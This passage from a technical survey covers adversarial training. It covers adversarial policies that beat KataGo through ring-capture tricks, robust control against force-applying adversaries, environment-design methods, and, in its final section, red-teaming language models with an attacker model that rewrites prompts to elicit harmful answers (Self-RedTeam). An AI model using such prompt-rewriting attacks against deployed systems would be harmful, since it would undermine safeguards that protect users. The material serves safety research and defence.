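Rudolph and colleagues computed exact exploitability for much smaller games, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for this calculation. Researchers can instead freeze a trained solver and train a new adversary solely to beat it, as Timbers and colleagues did. Papers on this test call the frozen solver the victim.

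### Freezing the solver

Freezing the solver leaves only one learner. If the solver follows a fixed policy π, the adversary that plays b in state s reaches state s′ with probability

P_π(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The solver is now a fixed part of the environment, which removes the cycling that occurs when two players learn at once. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used this set-up to attack agents trained by self-play. The adversary could affect what the solver observed only through its own actions in the game, not by tampering with the solver's inputs directly.

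A trained adversary only approximates the best response, so its results give only a lower bound on the solver's exploitability. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, there are no draws, and the players take each side equally often. If the adversary wins a share w of its games, the solver's exploitability is at least 2w − 1, so a win rate of 97% means an exploitability of at least 0.94.

A high win rate could also mean that the adversary has become the better player. To rule this out, researchers compare how much compute was used to train each player and check whether the adversary loses to opponents that the solver beats.

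### Simulated football and wrestling

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and its opponent tries to stop it. The runner's usual self-play opponent won 47% of games. The adversary won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also won without standing. At a Nash equilibrium, no opponent could have beaten the runner more than 47% of the time, so self-play had not reached one.

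To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the normal opponent, losing 78% of games, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw. Opponents that moved randomly or lay motionless won less than 1% of games, which shows that strange behavior alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

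The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one solver fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other solvers, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did even worse when both players had four-legged bodies, which have fewer joints for the solver to observe.

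Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the runner's extra training had at least forced the adversary to make physical contact.

### The attack on KataGo

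These robots were not especially capable, and a stronger solver might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Much like AlphaZero, KataGo trains by self-play and combines a neural network with tree search. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

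The adversary had grey-box access, which means it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. A program like AlphaZero normally predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary used KataGo's network for this. It started from random weights and trained first against early versions of KataGo. As it began to win, it moved on to later versions, and KataGo was given more search.

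The first adversary exploited how Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules used here give a player no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without removing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

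A second adversary, trained against KataGo with this rule, found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger and capture the small group inside first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before it loses the ring.

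The table gives this adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

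The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some theorists had expected such cycles to fade as players of real games became stronger.

The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned the method from the game records. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

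### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three changes to training could remove the weakness. They estimated that the original ring-building adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), about 10% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues had put the share at 14%.

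KataGo's official training already included one defence. In December 2022, its developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-built positions with a ring attack under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

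Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions, which had trained on such positions for longer. Against the version from December 2023, a new ring-building adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary instead induced KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then kept KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

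Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the ring-building adversary's win rate had fallen to 3% at 4,096 visits and the gift adversary's to zero at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days. KataGo's own training had by then taken about 41,500 GPU-days. The adversary learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Pelrine used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

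The second defence was repeated adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues started with a 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary, and ran nine rounds. In each round, the solver trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved solver. Over the nine rounds, training took 282 GPU-days for the solver and 5,114 for the adversary, 18 times as much.

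The final solver beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary, trained against this final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also weakened the solver in ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the KataGo version it had started from.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days, and it reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, although it had never trained against a transformer. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

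The next table compares earlier adversaries with ones trained against the finished defence. The last column gives the compute used to train the new adversary, including the network it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | Earlier adversary | New adversary, 4,096 visits | New adversary, 65,536 visits | Cost of new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
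| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | about 3% (300 visits) | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | – | 78% | 467% |

In the transformer result, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the solver, so the result does not show that the attack takes little computation. Most of the adversary's computation went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting that attack to the transformer took 409 GPU-days.

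A defence that looks almost perfect against earlier adversaries can thus lose most of its games to a new one. The difference between earlier and new adversaries also matters for language models, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports results for both fixed prompts and attacks that adapt to the defended model.

Even a newly trained adversary can miss a weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final solver from the nine rounds, without using the solvers from earlier rounds. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, and further training had stopped helping. The ninth-round adversary won 59% against the same solver at 4,096 visits, so the new adversaries' low win rates did not show that a moderate amount of search made the solver safe.

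### Why the defences fail

Self-play may produce too few kinds of position. A program playing a copy of itself gains little by building a ring that the copy would never attack. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because the transformer had learned only from its own games and still developed the weakness. The weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program became stronger.

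The transformer's record against professionals also supports this explanation. It lost one of its three games after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed it until Wu added positions from the sequence to the training data. The transformer had trained without those positions.

But missing positions cannot fully explain the losses. After nine rounds and many games against ring-building adversaries, the solver still lost to one that put a smaller group inside the ring. A human who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop the others. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general. This failure is the strongest evidence that poor generalisation is part of the problem.

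Wu had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. The transformer's losses are evidence that convolution isn't the only cause, but architecture may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Each then played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91%.

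Neither network had trained by self-play, so learning from human games does not prevent the weakness either. The mixed network did better, which shows that architecture can help against a known attack. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against that network, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had also done well against the original adversary before losing to a retrained one.

The search for attacks may also be too narrow. In the nine rounds, each adversary started from the previous one, and all of them built rings. The gift attack came from a run that started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had learned to build rings. But another run from the same starting point produced a ring attack, so changing the starting point does not guarantee a different attack. Compute is also a limit. Several of the nine attack runs made slow progress, and some ended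 before the adversary could beat a solver that used a lot of search, which left the next solver with a weak opponent to learn from.

Methods that find attacks with less compute would help with this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs no trained adversary to search for many different situations in which an agent fails. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, since defending against any one known attack takes little compute. Narrow attacks explain the lack of variety in the solver's training, but not why it failed to generalise from the many rings it did see.

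They also suggest training against a population of strategies, as PSRO does, or using regularisation, as DeepMind's Stratego program does. Neither approach outperformed generic policy-gradient methods in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, although the games it used were much easier to explore than Go.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, all of which made attacks harder, but none withstood a new adversary. Their tests do not cover the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

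## What happens when the adversary controls the environment?

A Go adversary can win only by making legal moves, but an adversary that controls the environment can make the task impossible. It might push a robot harder than the robot's motors can resist, or build a maze with no path to the exit. The solver then fails whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Much of the research on these adversaries is about how to limit them without making them useless for training.

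### Forces on a simulated robot

Robots that learn in simulation often fail on real hardware because the simulator's friction or masses are slightly wrong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats such errors as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot's feet meet an extra force against their direction of motion. A robot that can withstand many forces should therefore cope with many floors.

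Pinto and colleagues' method, RARL, is a zero-sum Markov game. At each time step, the solver moves the robot's joints and the adversary applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body. The solver receives the task's reward r, and the adversary −r. Training alternates between the players: the solver learns for a number of updates while the adversary stays frozen, then the adversary learns while the solver stays frozen. They trained both players with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

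"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) used five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and moving a half-cheetah (a flat two-legged body), a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary pushed on the pole, the swimmer's centre, the feet of the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, and the half-cheetah's torso. For each task, the paper compared 50 solvers trained with RARL to 50 trained with TRPO alone, using different random seeds.

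Even when tested without an adversary, the RARL solvers scored higher on average than the TRPO solvers on all four moving robots. RARL's best solver also beat TRPO's best on the half-cheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and the walker (5,854 to 5,418). TRPO's best solver was slightly ahead on the hopper and the swimmer, so RARL's higher average on those two robots came from having fewer bad runs.

Pinto and colleagues then changed the robots' mass and the floor's friction without retraining. Their graphs show that the TRPO solvers lost much of their reward when friction changed, while the RARL solvers lost less. When they varied mass and friction together on the hopper and half-cheetah, RARL did better for most combinations. All these tests took place in the same simulator, so they do not show that the solvers would work on a real robot.

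RARL depends on how much force the adversary may use. If the adversary can use no force, RARL is the same as ordinary training. Raising the limit makes the solver practise on worse cases. Pinto and colleagues warned that a very high limit makes learning unstable.

### Instability in a system with one variable

Training can also become unstable when the dynamics are as simple as possible. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic control, a standard model in which the state changes linearly and the costs are squares. In their main example the state is a single number x, the solver chooses u, and the adversary chooses w:

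x_{t+1} = 2.7·x_t − 0.45·u_t − 0.15·w_t

At each step the solver loses x² + u² − 2.0736·w², and the adversary gains that amount. The solver therefore tries to keep x near 0 with little effort, and the adversary tries to drive x away from 0, but the force it uses reduces its gain.

Both players use linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training adjusts only the two numbers K and L. Each step then multiplies x by

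2.7 + 0.45·K + 0.15·L

If this factor lies between −1 and 1, x shrinks towards 0 and the system is stable.

K = −4.6 can fail as a starting point, though it looks reasonable because x is multiplied by 0.63 at each step without an adversary. The adversary can raise this factor to 1 by choosing L = 2.47, and x then never shrinks. Each step adds (1 + K²)·x², or 22.2x², to the adversary's payoff and subtracts 12.6x² as a penalty for its force. The difference accumulates at every step, so the payoff has no upper limit and the adversary has no best response. When Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary from this starting point, L rose until the system became unstable.

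The starting K fails a condition called robust stability. In general the condition involves a matrix equation, but with one variable it requires only that the adversary's penalty for keeping x from shrinking be larger than its gain. K = −6.6 meets the condition, because the adversary would incur a penalty of 49.1x² per step to gain 44.6x².

Alternating training can fail even from K = −6.6. The adversary's best response to that K is L = −2.56, which incurs a penalty of 13.6x² per step. Because the game is zero-sum, this penalty is added to the solver's score. If L then stays fixed while the solver trains, the solver can move to K = −2.92, where the factor is about 1 and its own penalty is only 9.6x² per step. The solver now gains about 4x² per step, so its score keeps rising while x stays large and rises faster if x grows. In the simulation, the solver's training destabilised the system it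 was supposed to control.

Zhang and colleagues fix this by letting the solver take only one small step before the adversary finds its new best response. They prove that if the starting policy is robustly stable and the solver's steps are small enough, every later policy is robustly stable too and training converges to the equilibrium. The proof applies to linear systems, and there is no comparably simple way to test whether a robot's neural-network policy is robustly stable at the start.

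### When the adversary is too strong

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that for systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. The adversary can therefore overwhelm a solver that might have learned to resist it given more time.

The REINFORCE update shows why such a solver stops improving. If the reward is the same whatever the solver does, the average update is proportional to

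Σ_a π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σ_a π(a) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual updates still move the weights, but only at random.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues observed this with a simulated hopper in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Their adversary twisted the hopper's joints, at first with at most 10% of the solver's strength. They raised the limit to 100% over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the adversary drove the solver's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

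A fixed cap on force would prevent this, but someone has to find the right cap for each task, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust the adversary during training.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduces QARL, a method that limits the adversary's skill instead of its strength. QARL gives the adversary a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature τ, so the adversary aims for its strategy in a quantal response equilibrium. It pushes almost at random when τ is large and plays close to a best response when τ is near 0. During training, QARL lowers τ as far as it can while keeping the solver's expected return above a chosen threshold.

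Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks. They measured robustness as average reward under changed conditions, such as different masses and friction, with no adversary present. Compared with SAC, a standard algorithm trained without an adversary, RARL improved robustness by 10.1% and QARL by 48.7%. Applying the same automatic schedule to the adversary's maximum force lowered robustness by 3.3%, so on these tasks limiting the adversary's skill worked much better than limiting its strength. In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The QARL solver learned to anchor itself with one leg and could withstand four times the wind force used in training. The RARL solver never learned to reach the goal.

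The adversary can also ease off when the solver is in trouble. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, observed that a RARL adversary kept a simulated walker close to the ground, where it learned little about walking. In their method, RACER, the adversary receives

−(r + R(s))

where r is the solver's reward and R(s) measures how risky the state s is. R(s) rises, for example, as the walker's torso drops below a set height. The adversary pays this penalty, so it gains less by keeping the walker in a fall. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the solver does not receive what the adversary pays.

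RACER also changes how SAC estimates future reward. SAC trains two networks to make the estimate and uses the lower of their two values, which guards against overestimation. With an adversary present, the two values can differ widely. If they are 100 and 60, SAC uses 60, although their average is 80. RACER penalises large differences between them.

Wu and colleagues added RACER to QARL and compared it with earlier methods on four tasks. After training, they froze each solver and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the solver's return over five random seeds.

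| Method | Walker | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest average on every task, but five seeds are too few to confirm differences of this size. On the walker, its lead over RARL is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. QARL beat RARL on only two of the four tasks, so its large advantage in the earlier study did not appear here. In a separate test of the penalty on disagreement, solvers did better with the penalty than without it on all four tasks at strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001, but worse on all four at 0.001. Random variation between runs may explain this odd pattern.

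A further approach rewards the adversary for leaving the task solvable. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, train an additional agent, the oracle, to do as well as possible in whatever environment the adversary has created. The adversary then receives

−c · (solver's return) + (1 − c) · (oracle's return)

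With c = 1, this is the usual zero-sum reward. With c = 1/2, the adversary receives half the difference between the oracle's return and the solver's, so it gets no reward for an environment where both fail.

They also treat the solver as the player that commits first, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium. If ψ*(θ) is the adversary's best response to a solver with weights θ, the solver follows the full derivative of its payoff u:

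du/dθ = ∂u/∂θ + (dψ*/dθ) · ∂u/∂ψ

Ordinary gradient training uses only the first term. The second term accounts for how the adversary will react, but it requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights. Huang and colleagues used small networks and left more efficient ways of computing the term to later work.

The method was tested in a simulation where the solver drove a car that had to merge onto a highway, while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. The zero-sum adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane every time, and the solver learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With c = 1/2, the solver learned to enter the highway and move straight across to the far lane, and it coped much better with drivers of varying aggressiveness.

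In a moon-landing game, the adversary delayed the solver's commands. Setting c to 0.4 or 0.5 worked best. When c was 0, where the adversary only helps the oracle, the solvers were not robust, and when it was 0.6 or 1, they were overly cautious. At c = 0.5, training was also steadier with the full derivative than with ordinary gradient steps.

### Designing tasks by regret

Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the solver's return. It matters even more when the adversary designs the whole task, because the easiest way to make a solver fail is to set an impossible task. Suppose an adversary chooses between a solvable maze and an impossible one. Reaching the exit earns a return of 1, and the solver currently solves the first maze 30% of the time.

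| | Solvable maze | Impossible maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 1 | 0 |
| Solver's return | 0.3 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.7 | 0 |

Given a solvable maze and an impossible one, a minimax adversary, which minimises the solver's return, always picks the impossible one. If the solver got better at the solvable maze, the adversary would only have a stronger incentive to avoid it. The minimax objective does not help the solver either, because every policy, including one that never moves, has a worst-case return of 0. An adversary that maximises regret picks the solvable maze until the solver always gets through it.

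Dennis and colleagues relate these objectives to older rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Minimising the worst loss is Abraham Wald's rule, and minimising the worst regret is Leonard Savage's. Training on tasks chosen uniformly at random, which roboticists call domain randomisation, corresponds to Laplace's rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely.

Minimising worst-case regret provably produces a solver that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that a single policy can do this and that the gap between the returns for success and failure is larger than the range of returns within either. Suppose success earns between 0.8 and 1, and failure earns between 0 and 0.1. A solver that succeeds in every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.2, while one that fails in any solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it cannot minimise worst-case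 regret.

### PAIRED

The best achievable return is usually unknown. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues propose, estimates it with a second solver. The adversary builds an environment, both solvers attempt it several times, and the estimated regret is

(best return of the second solver) − (average return of the solver)

The adversary and the second solver both learn to maximise this number, and the first solver learns to minimise it. If the maze is impossible, both solvers earn 0, so the adversary earns 0 too.

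PAIRED also tends to make tasks gradually harder. If faster solutions earn more reward, the second solver might earn 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. When the solver fails in both, the adversary earns more by building the short maze. Once the solver has learned to solve short mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones to earn anything.

The adversary and the second solver have the same goal, so we can treat them as one team in a zero-sum game against the solver. Dennis and colleagues prove that if this team plays a joint best response and the game is at a Nash equilibrium, the solver minimises its worst-case regret. The best response must be joint because otherwise the players can be at a Nash equilibrium without having learned anything. For example, if the adversary builds only impossible mazes and both solvers fail in every maze, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.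 Neither solver can solve an impossible maze, and the adversary earns nothing from a solvable maze that both solvers fail. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can guarantee only that the solver does at least as well as the second solver in every environment.

The experiments with PAIRED used grid mazes in which the solver saw only the area near it. The adversary placed the solver, the exit and then the walls, one object at a time. The paths that the solver could complete grew longer during training with PAIRED, but not with random mazes or a minimax adversary, even when the minimax adversary came from a population of adversaries.

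After training, the solvers faced mazes designed by people. There were five solvers per method, with ten attempts each.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED did best, but its 18% success rate is only nine successes in 50 attempts. All the methods did well in easier tests, such as an open grid with scattered blocks, although the minimax solvers were noticeably worse when there were many blocks.

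### Choosing from random levels

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train because it must place a series of objects before it receives any reward. Minqi Jiang, Michael Dennis and colleagues showed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that a learned adversary may be unnecessary. They generated mazes at random, estimated the solver's regret on each, and trained the solver only on mazes with high estimated regret. Their solvers did better on unfamiliar mazes than solvers trained with PAIRED. The adversary in this method is just a rule for choosing among random mazes, so it cannot collapse or fall behind the solver.

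In *No Regrets* (2024), Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found that the regret estimates used in such methods tracked regret poorly. The estimates instead followed the solver's success rate, so solvers spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The paper proposed scoring each level by p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate on it. The score is highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds, so impossible levels score zero without the need for a second solver. This rule did better than the earlier methods on several tasks with a clear success or failure, including grid mazes. But the score doesn't distinguish impossible levels from those that are merely too hard for now, and the method has none of the guarantees that come with minimising worst-case regret.

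### Keeping the adversary realistic

In some applications, recorded data can show what the adversary should be allowed to do. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which the solver drives a car and the adversary controls other traffic. The scenes come from recordings of real driving, and a model trained on such data gives the probability P(y) that another vehicle would follow a path y. If the solver's return is J(y) when the vehicle does so, the ideal adversary chooses y with probability proportional to

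P(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ)

Suppose the other driver merges normally with probability 0.98, which gives the solver a return of 1, and cuts in sharply with probability 0.02, which gives a return of 0. The adversary then chooses the sharp cut-in 5% of the time if τ = 1 and 53% of the time if τ = 0.25. It never chooses a manoeuvre that has zero probability in the traffic model, however much damage that manoeuvre would do.

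The traffic model generates several paths, and a quick geometric calculation estimates how badly the solver would do against each one. The adversary samples from these paths, favouring the most damaging. It also learns from pairs of paths, raising the probability of the more damaging one, with a penalty for moving away from the original traffic model.

The researchers trained solvers with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, then tested them in recorded traffic and against four kinds of attack. The table gives average crash rates. CAT is an earlier method that chooses paths likely to cause a collision, and the heuristic attacker follows hand-written rules.

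| Solver trained against | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes across all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 24.0% |
| ADV-0 without learning from pairs | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 28.7% |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 32.0% |

The most damaging attacker, the heuristic one, caused collisions in 70% of scenes with a trained solver, compared with 41% for ADV-0, but solvers that trained against it crashed more often than those that trained against ADV-0. Solvers also learned less when the temperature τ was close to 0, so that the adversary always chose the worst path, than at τ = 0.1. At τ = 5, the adversary chose almost at random and exposed few weaknesses.

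The solver trained with ADV-0 also had fewer near misses in simulations of unusually dangerous scenes recorded on real roads. When other cars reacted to it, its near-miss rate was 63%, compared with 83% for the CAT solver and 90% for the one trained only on recorded traffic.

The researchers also prove a lower bound on how well the solver will do in real traffic. If V_max is the largest possible value and D is the average KL divergence between the adversary and the traffic model, the real return is at least the return against the adversary minus

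(√2 · γ / (1 − γ)) · V_max · √D

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this term is 14 times V_max even when D is only 0.01. The bound is then too loose to be useful, so the case for ADV-0 depends on its test results.

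## How are language models trained against an attacker model?

In these games, the solver is a language model that answers requests. The adversary is a second language model, or the same one in another role, that writes prompts and earns reward when the solver gives a harmful answer. It has less need for a model of realistic behavior than an adversary that controls traffic, because a user could send the solver any text that the adversary can produce. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer.

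### Collecting attacks and retraining

Safety training usually proceeds in rounds. In a step called red teaming, people or programs search for prompts that make a finished model give harmful answers. Developers then train the model to refuse those prompts, and the search starts again.

Each side in this process trains against a fixed opponent. The attackers find prompts that work on the current model, which may be many prompts that exploit the same flaw. The solver learns to resist those prompts, but its training doesn't adapt when attackers try something else. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that models trained on fixed collections of attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

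In game theory, these rounds are alternating best responses, which never settle in rock-paper-scissors. Developers can keep old attacks in the training data, much as fictitious play keeps old opponents. This stops the solver from losing its defenses against them, but it still trains on each new kind of attack only after someone has found it.

### Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the round to a single training step. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses one language model as both adversary and solver, with different instructions for each role. After every batch of exchanges, the model is updated on its experience in both roles.

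Each exchange starts from a plain request, called a seed. The researchers took 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, a large collection of synthetic prompts. Half the seeds are harmful, and half are benign requests that resemble harmful ones. If all the seeds were harmful, the solver could win every exchange by refusing everything.

Half of the harmful seed prompts and half of the benign ones go to the solver unchanged, and the adversary rewrites the rest. It tries to make harmful requests harder to recognise and benign ones look suspicious, without changing their intent. The solver sees only the finished prompt and answers it. Both roles reason in writing before they act, but neither sees the other's reasoning.

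A judge labels each exchange by whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The main experiments used WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the judge. The labels determine the payoff. The solver gains h for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses f for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one.

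| Prompt | Solver's answer | Solver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | h + f |
| harmful | harmless, but not a refusal | h − f |
| harmful | harmful | −h − f |
| benign | harmless, and not a refusal | h + f |
| benign | refusal | h − f |
| benign | harmful | f − h |

The adversary receives the negative of the solver's payoff, so it can win by getting the solver to give a harmful answer or refuse a benign request.

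Two further reward terms are not part of this zero-sum payoff. Each role gets a small reward for separating its reasoning from its move in the required format and an equal penalty for failing to. The adversary also gets a reward if the judge gives its rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or benign, and a penalty if not. Without the label term, the adversary could turn most of the benign seeds into harmful prompts, and the solver would no longer practise telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

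### One set of weights, two opposite rewards

Self-RedTeam trains with REINFORCE++, a variant of PPO that does without a separate network for estimating future reward. If a role P ends its turn with total reward R_P, the credit for the token (word fragment) at position t is

A_t = R_P − β · Σ_{i≥t} log( π(y_i) / π_ref(y_i) )

Here π(y_i) is the probability the current model gives its i-th token, and π_ref(y_i) is the probability the model gave it before training. The sum penalizes the model for moving away from π_ref, with a weight β of 0.01. Such a penalty can damp cycling, as in magnetic mirror descent, but nobody has proved that it does so here.

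The algorithm then subtracts the average credit and divides by the standard deviation, separately for each role. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the solver wins 90% of exchanges. A shared average would be 0, so a rare success by the adversary would get the same weight as each of its many failures. With separate normalisation, the adversary's average is −0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so a success gets +3 and a failure −0.33. The solver gets −3 for a loss and +0.33 for a win. Both roles therefore learn more from each unusual outcome than from each common one. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for a single model that learns from opposite rewards.

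Training on the game alone makes the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the full method also trains it to reproduce 30,000 of the starting model's replies to harmless requests. The examples include reasoning that the model wrote afterwards to fit each reply.

Sharing weights between the solver and the adversary saves memory, since only one model has to fit on the hardware. But the solver's caution can also carry over to the adversary. After training, the Llama 3.1 8B adversary refused 25% of requests to rewrite a prompt, while the three Qwen 2.5 models refused at most 0.11%.

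### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified game. A harmful answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe, useful answer can score up to 1. The adversary's payoff is the negative of the score. According to the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the solver gives a safe answer to every prompt.

The proof needs two steps. Let π* be the solver's equilibrium policy and α* the adversary's. The solver could refuse everything and earn 0, and at equilibrium it cannot gain by switching, so

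u(π*, α*) ≥ 0

The adversary cannot gain by switching either, even to a strategy that sends the same prompt y every time. Therefore

u(π*, y) ≥ u(π*, α*) ≥ 0

for every prompt y. If the solver always gives the same answer to y, that answer cannot be harmful, because a harmful answer scores −1.

But language models usually choose their words at random, and then the theorem limits only the average score. Suppose the solver answers a prompt harmfully with probability p, and its safe answers to that prompt earn s. Its average score is (1 − p)·s − p, which is at least 0 whenever

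p ≤ s / (1 + s)

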